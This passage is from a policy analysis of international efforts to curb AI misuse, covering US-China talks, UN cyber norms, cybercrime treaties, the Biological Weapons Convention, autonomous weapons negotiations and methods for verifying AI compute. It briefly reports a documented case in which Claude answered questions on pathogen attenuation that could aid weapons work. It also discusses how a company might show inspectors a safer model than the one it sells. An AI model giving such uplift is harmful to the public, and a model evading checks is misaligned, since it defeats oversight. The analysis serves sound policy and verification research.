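The Carnegie Endowment considers scepticism about official talks "appropriate" after Geneva, and calls a grand bargain to ease AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Talks could do harm if they led governments to delay improving their own defences, or if one side used them mainly to gather intelligence. These objections are strong against trading away chips or relying on unverified promises, but weaker against a hotline, which costs little and does not require either country to slow down.

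Chinese analysts are more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and credits the Beijing summit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. For AI, that will depend on whether officials with the right expertise meet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce who will respond on the channel and what counts as an incident. Neither country would have to give up any advantage in AI to do so.

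## What do cyber, biological and autonomous weapons negotiations show?

Governments were negotiating over cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons long before the AI summits or the new dialogue between Washington and Beijing. These older talks have a longer record, so they give a better idea of what governments will accept and what they will refuse. AI is now also a subject in all three.

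### Norms for cyberspace

Since 2003 the UN General Assembly has set up six groups of governmental experts on information security. Each had between 15 and 25 members, including officials from the United States, Russia and China, and could issue findings only if every member accepted them. Rice and Lindsey Curtet list agreed reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The first group and the 2016–17 group did not agree on a report.

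In 2013 the experts agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to cyberspace. This made it harder for a government to argue that the Charter's ban on using force against other states does not cover cyberattacks. In 2015 they added 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed without opposition. Under these norms, states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to cyber emergencies. They should also help a state whose infrastructure is under attack, cooperate against criminals and terrorists, and report software flaws responsibly. In 2021, after cyberattacks during the COVID-19 pandemic, negotiators explicitly included health care in the infrastructure that states should not damage.

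One norm especially relevant to misuse by criminals is that states should not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. If a gang in one country used AI agents to shut down a hospital in another, the hospital's government could send evidence to the gang's government and ask it to act. But the norm covers only operations that a government knows about, which gives governments a reason not to investigate, and a government that ignores the evidence breaks no binding rule.

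The 2016–17 group was supposed to go further and explain how international law applies. Its members could not agree on self-defence, the law of war, or countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps a state may take in response to another state's unlawful act. Cuba's expert objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations and help states justify using force on their own authority. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that some governments seemed to want no limits on what they could do in cyberspace.

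States had reached the earlier agreement partly because it left this dispute open. Suppose one country's military hackers shut down another's power grid, and the victim wants to disable the server they used. Both governments can accept that international law applies, because each expects the law to favour it. An agreement that settled whether the victim may disable the server would disappoint one of them. The 2021 group reached agreement again by keeping its statement on the law of war short and publishing national views separately. About 30 states and two regional organisations have since explained how they think the law applies, and Rice and Lindsey Curtet find that these views still differ on when the law of war limits cyber operations.

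### How the UN cyber talks treat AI

A UN working group open to every member state met from 2021 to 2025. According to *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder*, its members agreed in their final report that AI had made malicious cyber activity easier, including through AI-generated malware and deepfakes. They also agreed that the safety and security of AI systems matter, as does training data.

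The European Union and several developing countries wanted to give AI threats priority. The United States and Israel opposed any detailed treatment, which they considered outside both the group's mandate and the scope of its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism also works by consensus, so either country can block an AI recommendation there, but other governments can still raise AI as a threat. The Mechanism has yearly plenary meetings and two thematic groups, one for specific security challenges and one for helping countries build skills. The first group would be the natural place to discuss AI agents that break into networks.

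*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* argues that governments need no new mandate for AI because the existing norms concern behaviour and intent. The argument holds for attacks but is weaker for decisions that developers make before an attack. Under the closest norm, states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a general-purpose model is not a malicious tool just because someone could use it in an attack. The norms therefore give little guidance on whether a government should let a company publish the weights of such a model.

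### Crime treaties and willing coalitions

Governments have accepted binding duties on cybercrime more readily than on their own cyber operations, because a treaty against fraud restrains criminals rather than the governments negotiating it. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has been open for signature since 2001. Russia never joined, partly because the convention lets investigators obtain some data stored in another country without asking that country's government. Russia proposed a UN treaty instead.

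The General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention without a vote in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification. Its description of fraud includes causing a loss by deceiving a person through a computer system, which fits scams that use a cloned voice well. It also requires states to help one another collect electronic evidence of other serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

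Human rights groups fear that governments will use this duty to pursue critics abroad, since some countries punish criticism with sentences that long. The convention lets a state refuse a request if it has good reason to think the real purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions. That safeguard is necessary, but it depends on the judgement of the government that receives the request, and a government that shelters criminals could use it as an excuse to refuse. Wider membership brings in countries where gangs work, but it also reduces trust among the members.

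The Counter Ransomware Initiative avoids much of this problem because it has no treaty and does not try to include everyone. The White House launched it in 2021, without Russia, to improve cooperation against criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment. It now has 74 members. They have discussed at its summits how to use AI to track attackers and protect critical infrastructure, including hospital networks. In 2023, many of them pledged that their national government bodies would not pay ransoms.

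Britain and France lead another coalition, the Pall Mall Process, which deals with companies that sell hacking tools. Participating states have drawn up a voluntary code of practice, in which they acknowledge that AI helps defenders but will probably make such tools easier to get and their misuse harder to monitor.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
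| Budapest Convention | 76 parties in early 2025, without Russia or China | Outlaw cybercrimes and help foreign investigators | Gangs can work from countries outside |
| UN Cybercrime Convention | Open to every state | Similar duties, with wider sharing of evidence | Parties may distrust one another's requests |
| Counter Ransomware Initiative | 74 members | Cooperate on defence and on tracking attackers | No legal duties |
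| Pall Mall Process | States and other groups, led by Britain and France | Follow a voluntary code on commercial hacking tools | Sellers can look for buyers elsewhere |

*AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* concludes that such efforts will have limited impact while the main AI cyber powers refuse meaningful limits on their own capabilities. That is probably true of attacks by states, but it is too pessimistic about crime. A hospital that receives a warning through the Counter Ransomware Initiative can fix the weakness a gang is exploiting, whether or not Russia or China supports the initiative.

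### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, and nearly every state has joined. Its parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also may not make equipment for delivering such agents as weapons. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and the treaty needs no list of forbidden germs or methods.

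The convention also requires each party to prevent anyone on its territory from doing what the ban forbids, so it is relevant to terrorists as well as states.

But the convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In the early 1970s the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons and thought they had limited military use, so it accepted a ban it could not verify. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

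Biology is also unusually hard to inspect. A country that wants a chemical arsenal needs large quantities of particular chemicals, whereas a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock within days. The equipment also has ordinary uses. Lewis (2026) recalls in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that negotiators once considered restricting breweries because their fermentation tanks can also grow germs.

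Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors visit 10,000 laboratories and factories, five of which secretly work on weapons. They raise an alarm at 90% of the guilty sites and 2% of the innocent ones. On average, they would raise 4.5 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 2% of the alarms would be correct. A government with a real weapons programme could deny it by pointing to the many false alarms elsewhere.

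In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have addressed at least part of this problem. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages, which would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft, saying that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Some other states also objected, particularly over export controls, but most had been willing to continue. The talks worked by consensus and ended without a protocol. At a conference in December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended the meeting for a year.

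The American objection had some force, because random visits could expose a drug company's secrets and still miss a small hidden laboratory. But declarations and visits might have made a large programme like the Soviet one harder to hide, and rejecting them left the convention with almost no way to check compliance. In 2022 the parties set up a new working group that could consider verification again. In September 2025 President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention using an AI verification system. AI could help analysts search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for suspicious patterns, but verification would still be difficult because the same tank can make a vaccine or a weapon.

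### Would a new agreement on AI and biological weapons work?

Calls for an agreement on AI and biological weapons grew in 2026, after American researchers used AI to design new viruses. The viruses attack bacteria such as *E. coli*, not people. Dario Amodei proposed to the Security Council a ban with a system to verify it. In September, Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, urged the American and Chinese presidents to begin work on the problem immediately.

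Three weeks earlier, James Lewis had called demands for an international agreement "disconnected from reality" in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis, an American think tank. Lewis argues that governments must first share a sense of danger, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that the danger requires joint action. To him, China and Russia seem unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and he says China believes it can manage those risks without pausing development.

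Lewis also wants few participants, because each additional government makes agreement harder. The UN is therefore the wrong place to start, and companies should not negotiate as equals of states. China has to take part, but it might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In past talks on conventional arms, Lewis writes, China proposed limits that would have covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

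The Biological Weapons Convention supports some of this argument. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted matching drafts before other countries joined, so a small start did lead to wide membership. But no biological equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis preceded the agreement. The ban was easy to accept partly because the Americans saw little use for the weapons. A shared lack of interest in a weapon can therefore be enough for an agreement, although the Soviet programme shows it may not ensure compliance.

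Finally, Lewis argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. AI might help someone design a more sophisticated weapon without making it any easier to control. Paxton also calls such weapons slow and operationally unpredictable. This is a good reason to think that most armies won't want them, but it applies less to a terrorist group that wants mass death and doesn't care who dies. Lewis also understates past use, mentioning only a salad bar and a subway car. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

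Paxton gives a different reason to negotiate, though not in reply to Lewis. Paxton worries that the United States and China will misread each other, even if neither wants a biological weapon. If the United States took a large lead in AI and shut China out, Chinese leaders might suspect that the Americans could use the lead to design pathogens. China might then expand its own defensive research, and American officials might mistake that research for a weapons programme and respond in kind. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive steps look threatening to the other.

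Talks could reduce such suspicions without a new treaty, so they could help even if Lewis's doubts about a formal agreement are justified. But the two sides would have to offer more than promises, which neither has much reason to accept after the Soviet deception.

A ban specifically on AI assistance would also need a workable definition of assistance. In September 2026, Anthropic published its first documented cases of misuse that could support biological weapons development. To judge intent, the company considered technical signs, such as whether a user was working with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, along with the user's institution, country, research experience and any attempt to hide their identity. In one case, Claude answered questions because the user described work on attenuation, or weakening a pathogen. Scientists use attenuation to make vaccines, but the same research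 can teach someone what makes a pathogen dangerous. A rule that blocked all such answers would obstruct vaccine research, but allowing them all would also permit answers that could help someone develop a weapon.

Lewis's doubts about a new global treaty with inspectors are persuasive, because it would face the same obstacles as the 2001 protocol and relations between the major powers are now worse. The case for a narrower agreement is much stronger. Parties to the existing convention must already prevent private biological weapons work on their territory. They could agree that this duty includes testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities and making DNA suppliers screen their orders.

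Outsiders could check some of this without entering a laboratory. If a DNA supplier missed 30% of dangerous orders, ten disguised but harmless test orders would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of revealing at least one failure. Testers could question commercial AI models in a similar way. These checks would cover many of the services a terrorist would be likely to try, but they would reveal nothing about a secret state laboratory with its own model.

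### Autonomous weapons: what did states want?

Autonomous weapons can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. For example, an officer might send a drone to search an area for tanks, and the drone would select which ones to hit. Negotiations over these weapons concern their development and use by states, so they are only partly relevant to misuse by criminals or terrorists. A government that joins a ban gives up weapons its own army may want, which is a much bigger concession than agreeing to keep them from terrorists.

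Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the parties set up a formal expert group. The group's most recent mandate, set out in the United Nations' *Provisional agenda* for 2026, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus" the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding.

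By December 2025 the experts had provisionally agreed on a description of these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) noted that no part of the text had consensus until all of it did. According to a United Nations transcript, the experts' chair later told a preparatory meeting that they had adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention.

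In October, 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, says these states wanted 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Britain did not support their statement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama took a proposal for binding rules to the convention's review conference in Geneva, which began on 16 November.

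The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

Most participating governments thought the existing law inadequate because it was not written with automated targeting in mind. For example, an attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. An officer can judge this before firing at a tank on an empty road. But if the officer launches a drone that picks its target three hours later, the tank may by then be next to a school. Russia could reply that the officer should not launch the drone without being sure it can handle such a change.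 The law supports that answer, but it does not specify how far from the launch, or for how long, an officer may rely on the drone. A new protocol could set those limits.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Magnus Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the judgements are partisan, but the piece reports specific changes in wording.

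| Time | Wording under discussion | What it meant |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | A treaty with a deadline |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" | A possible return to the old mandate |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" | Unclear, even to many delegates |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" | Limits on weapons, but perhaps not binding ones |
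| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | A text with no settled content or legal force |

Russia had already blocked the agenda on the Monday. On the last night it reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold writes that the United States also weakened the text.

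The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

A two-thirds vote would probably have produced a different result from the consensus rule. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, more than the 86 needed for two-thirds of the 128 parties. Some of the 98 may not be parties, but even if a tenth were not, 88 would remain. Still, being open to negotiations is weaker than supporting a treaty, and some of these governments might have hesitated in an actual vote.

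The rule also helped whichever side was more willing to let the talks fail. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that delegates could not leave "with empty hands". Russia could accept having no agreement, because its weapons would have remained as unrestricted as before. As the talks ran past their Friday evening deadline, the pro-treaty states therefore had more reason to make concessions, and they made most of them.

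### Was the outcome progress?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the compromise, which he and the Swiss foreign ministry called a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. These assessments differ partly because they compare the outcome with different things. Under the old mandate, the experts could only formulate elements of an instrument, and now they may draft the instrument itself. That is a small advance, but far less than most participants wanted, and the United States and Russia can still block a binding text in 2028.

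The delay matters because the weapons are spreading. The Straits Times reports that armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used. A state that has bought thousands of these drones by 2028 will have more to lose from a ban than it does today.

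Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. After earlier disappointing talks under the same convention, groups of states negotiated separate treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and discourage companies in member states from making them, but it would not bind the countries developing the most advanced ones.

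It would also do only a little against terrorists. If fewer factories made autonomous weapons, an armed group would find fewer weapons to steal or buy, but it could still add open-source software to a commercial drone. To prevent that, governments would need criminal laws, export checks and police cooperation, which are closer to what the cybercrime treaties cover than to what countries are debating in Geneva.

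## Which conditions help or block international consensus?

Governments accepted a treaty on cybercrime but not inspections for biological weapons. They have repeatedly called AI misuse dangerous but have not agreed on how to test for it. Negotiators and researchers explain such differences with a fairly small set of conditions. These conditions need exact definitions, because otherwise it is easy to decide after a negotiation that the threat was "shared" or the subject "narrow".

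| Condition | Present when | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Outside threat | The harm comes mainly from people whom no participating government wants to protect | Governments restrain others, not themselves |
| Narrow subject | The text covers one weapon, substance or channel | There is less to dispute |
| Rules on use | The text restricts what people do, not what they may build, own or sell | Countries keep the technology's benefits |
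| Agreed evidence | Experts from the main parties published shared findings before governments decided | Governments argue about the response, not the facts |
| Triggering event | A dramatic harm, or the discovery of one, came shortly before the decision | Leaders pay attention |
| Checkable compliance | Others could detect a serious breach without relying on the suspect's word | Governments have less fear of cheating |
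| No single veto | The text can go ahead although one government objects | The most reluctant state has less power |

### When do experts change what governments want?

Shared findings should matter most when governments are unsure what they want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, starts from the premise that officials facing a complex new problem often don't know what is in their country's interest. A crisis makes them look for advice, and if the experts they consult agree, those experts can explain the causes, rule out some options and change what the government tries to achieve. The experts' influence lasts longer if they gain a settled role in ministries and international organisations.

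Haas calls such a network an epistemic community. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence and a practical aim. Haas expects them to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes, whereas a lobby would keep campaigning. Examples include the scientists who warned about ozone depletion and the American arms control experts whose ideas shaped the 1972 treaty on missile defences, as Cross (2013) recounts in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

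The main objection is that experts may owe their influence to politics rather than knowledge. Cross reviews critics who doubt that experts can easily reach decision-makers, suspect that some experts reflect their own country's strategic interests, and argue that experts succeed by bargaining, as everyone else does. Haas concedes part of this, writing that the distribution of power still strongly affects how far states follow expert networks.

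AI scientists fit the definition only partly. Many share a practical aim, but they disagree about evidence, such as whether a model's high score on a biology test predicts what a novice could do in a laboratory. Their access to governments is also uneven, since the US voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel. Studies that Cross summarises found that experts were more persuasive when they had respected quantitative data and when they tried to shape the start of a debate rather than the final decision. AI researchers have good data on what models can do but poor data on harm, so they will probably influence what governments discuss more than which agreements governments sign.

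### Why inspections can reveal too much or too little

Even governments that agree on a danger may fear that a rival will cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) assume that a state would arm if it expected to get away with it, and that the access inspectors need may also expose other military secrets. They therefore argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather attack or build up its own forces.

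Suppose a state would gain 10 by secretly building a banned weapon and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. If the chance of being caught is p, the average gain from cheating is 10(1 − p) − 30p, which is negative when p is above 25%. But if any inspection with more than a 15% chance of catching the state would also show a rival where to strike, no inspection can both deter cheating and keep the state safe. If the state could safely allow inspections with up to a 40% chance of catching it, any chance between 25% and 40% would work. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections didn't put the inspected state at risk, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the state could accept enough inspection to make cheating not worthwhile.

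They test the argument on arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow its government. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its low stocks of war material. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could monitor through spying. In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way to inspect intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted ones.

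Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can also blame the inspections. The missile treaty gives this objection some support, as Soviet leaders accepted inspections largely because they concluded that their military was hiding waste and incompetence, not vital secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader or unrest, can itself make arms control possible. The two explanations are compatible, because a new leader may see the same inspection as less dangerous.

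Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has civilian and military uses, and that states don't want arms control to limit the valuable civilian ones. AI is an especially hard case for arms control because the same model can repair software or attack it, whereas a warship looks different from a ferry.

### What could inspectors check in AI?

| What to check | What it could expose | How feasible it is |
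|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sites a rival could attack | Partly possible now for large data centres |
| What declared chips are doing | Model designs and customers' data | Researchers have designs but need to build and test them |
| Results of safety tests | Methods of attack and a model's weaknesses | Possible with access to the model |
| Incident reports | Victims' weak points and how defenders detect attacks | Easy to file, but omissions are hard to find |

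*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 78% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips. Large data centres are easier to recognise because of their cooling equipment. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres probably use more than 10 megawatts, while up to 30,000 smaller ones might have computing power equivalent to 1,000 advanced chips. At 100 sites a year, inspectors could need 13 years to visit all the large ones and 300 years to visit the smaller ones.

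Nuclear inspectors already use cameras that reveal whether anyone has tampered with them, and they check buildings against their plans. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests doing the same at data centres, partly to find hidden rooms. Suppliers' records could reveal undeclared sites, but inspectors might still miss a well-hidden one.

Counting chips does not show what they are used for. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a check that resembles the missile sensor. A device on the cables entering a data centre would turn the traffic into hashes, short codes that identify data without revealing it. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later choose some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility would compare the data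 with the declared work without showing it to the inspectors. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record.

Cankaya and colleagues have only a design so far, but they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, which is cheap for arms control. The device would not find undeclared data centres or determine which work breaks the rules, and it would depend on physical monitoring to stop operators from using a secret connection.

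Other methods are less developed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that secure processors for recording how a chip is used need more research. It calls a system in which several parties must approve a training run "speculative" because nobody has built a prototype. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 promising checks and includes loss of privacy among their drawbacks, but it prioritises the checks by informal judgement.

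Much of this work is designed for limits on large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that a ban on dangerous AI would be better, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write one. It therefore uses large training runs as a substitute. Such work could support an agreement between major powers to limit new models, but it would do little about a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a few chips.

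Safety tests are more relevant to misuse, but a company could show inspectors a safer model than the one it sells. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes how a user could detect that a company has substituted a model that behaves very differently. The method gives weaker guarantees against more elaborate cheating.

Incident reports are harder to check, because a government that reports nothing may have nothing to report. Comparing two independent lists can help show how many incidents are missing. Suppose a government reports 40 incidents, security companies record 50, and 20 are on both lists. The government has reported 40% of the incidents the companies know about. If its 40 reports are also about 40% of all incidents, the true total is probably about 100. But this estimate would be too low if both lists missed the same secret attacks,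 and they probably would miss many of the same operations by intelligence services.

### Why do large agreements ask for so little?

Checking compliance matters only if an agreement requires something. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) defines an agreement's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments can keep nearly all their promises by making easy ones, and the article compares them to school orchestras, which can rehearse less and still make few mistakes if they play easier music.

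The argument assumes that deeper agreements make cheating more tempting, and that only the threat of punishment prevents it. In a model of a trade agreement, two rounds of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Negotiators who want many members therefore have a reason to ask for little. The New Delhi summit's declaration fits this pattern.

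The main objection is that depth has several parts, which may affect participation differently. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined more than 200 environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* Specific duties reduced the number of countries that ratified, but monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect. Offers of money or technical help increased participation, as did procedures for settling disputes. However, a study of 162 countries and 220 agreements by two of the same researchers, Spilker and Koubi, found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. The evidence on monitoring is therefore mixed even for environmental treaties, where inspections rarely expose military secrets.

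The result on assistance is more useful for AI misuse. Poorer countries might accept specific duties to investigate fraud or test models if richer ones paid for training and equipment. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a fund for this kind of help.

Countries could also accept different duties. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) proposes a broad treaty on principles, with stricter protocols that a core group could adopt first. This approach would suit incident alerts better than model safeguards, because the country with the weakest safeguards limits how well all countries are protected.

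### Testing the conditions on nine cases

The table applies the seven definitions to six agreements and three failures. The Montreal Protocol is included as a comparison from outside security policy.

| Case | Outside threat | Narrow | Use | Evidence | Trigger | Checkable | No veto | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Binding ban |
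| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding limits |
| UN cyber experts, 2021 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Voluntary norms |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes | Political text |
| UN Cybercrime Convention, 2024 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Binding once in force |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Agreed in outline |
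| Biological inspections, 2001 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Failed |
| UN cyber experts, 2017 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Autonomous weapons treaty talks, 2026 | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No treaty mandate |

Several of these ratings are debatable. The biological weapons ban gets a "yes" for evidence because a UN group that included American and Soviet experts reported on the weapons' effects in 1969. The 2017 cyber talks get a "yes" for a trigger because the WannaCry ransomware had disrupted British hospitals a month before the talks failed.

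A narrow subject, rules on use and a triggering event all appear in both successes and failures, so none of them alone can explain the difference. For example, the anthrax letters of 2001 did not save the talks on biological inspections. Rice and Lindsey Curtet find it somewhat easier to start a dialogue about how people use a technology than about controlling innovation. Even if they are right, the cyber experts of 2017 were discussing how states behave and still failed to agree.

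A narrow subject may also be a good starting point for talks but not enough to secure an agreement. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece from a security policy centre in Geneva, argues that states almost always begin with limited, practical measures, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. The talks on autonomous weapons were also narrow, but after more than a decade they had not produced a treaty.

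The two groups of cyber experts make the most useful comparison because their ratings are identical. Only the 2021 group succeeded, and it did so after leaving most of the dispute over the law of war unsettled. Similarly, governments accepted a biological weapons ban without inspectors in 1972 but rejected a system of checks in 2001. In both pairs, the successful text demanded less, and the seven conditions don't include how much a text demands. Governments had also changed between the talks, so the wording may not fully explain the results.

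All three failures happened where one state could block the result, but so did three of the agreements. Removing the veto also partly just changes the form of failure, from a blocked agreement to one that some states refuse to join. At the Paris AI summit, the United States and Britain could not block the statement, so they did not sign it. A majority vote on autonomous weapons might likewise have started treaty talks without leading to a treaty that Russia or the United States would join.

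Only the cybercrime case clearly involves an outside threat. That case fits the idea that governments find it easier to restrain criminals than themselves, but an outside threat doesn't guarantee agreement. UN members have been negotiating a general convention against terrorism since 2000, and they still disagree about who counts as a terrorist.

Even among the successful agreements, few let members check whether others were complying. Most either required little or, like the biological weapons ban, left members unable to tell whether others were obeying. Checks therefore seem less important for getting countries to sign than for making the agreements effective.

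### How much can nine cases show?

Nine cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions, and some of the patterns could easily be due to chance. Agreed evidence is fully present in three cases, all of them successes. If those three ratings were assigned to cases at random, all three would go to successes 24% of the time, since six of the nine cases are successes. An outside threat is fully present in only one case, which would be a success two times out of three by chance.

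The conditions also overlap. A narrow subject is usually easier to check, and a triggering event can lead governments to commission the evidence they later agree on. The cases are not independent, because the cyber experts of 2021 knew why the previous group had failed. The table also leaves out problems on which negotiations never began, and these may include the hardest ones.

Real commitments are also hard to tell from easy ones. In 2024, the United States and China promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That promise may have had almost no depth at the time, but it could still matter if a future leader were tempted to let AI decide whether to use them. Measuring depth requires knowing what each government would have done without the agreement, which governments have good reasons to hide.

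### Does a high risk ranking predict agreement?

If governments agreed most readily on the gravest risks, the expert severity ratings in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would predict where agreements appear. Three of the study's top five risks make a good test because they have almost the same severity scores.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | International response so far |
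|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Several texts name it; older treaties ban some of it |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Warnings and calls for common standards, but no limits on the race |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | General language on democracy and markets, but no limits on how much power anyone may hold |

The different responses are better explained by who would have to change their behaviour than by severity, which differs too little to account for them. A rule against terrorists' use of AI mostly restrains people outside government. A rule against racing would restrain the leading developers and the states that want them to win, and a rule against concentrated power could restrain the governments writing it. According to GCSP's article, major powers are converging on four dangers (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation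 and loss of control), which don't include racing or concentrated power.

The same explanation covers the difference between cybercrime and governments' own cyber operations, which the Delphi study's single score for weapons and cyberattacks hides.

A ranking can still help put a risk on the agenda, as concern about frontier models did at Bletchley. But concern may be least likely to lead to agreement where cooperation would help most. Of the three risks, the experts expected practical measures to reduce competitive dynamics the most. Many of these measures would require the leading companies and countries to slow down together, and each would want proof that the others had done so.
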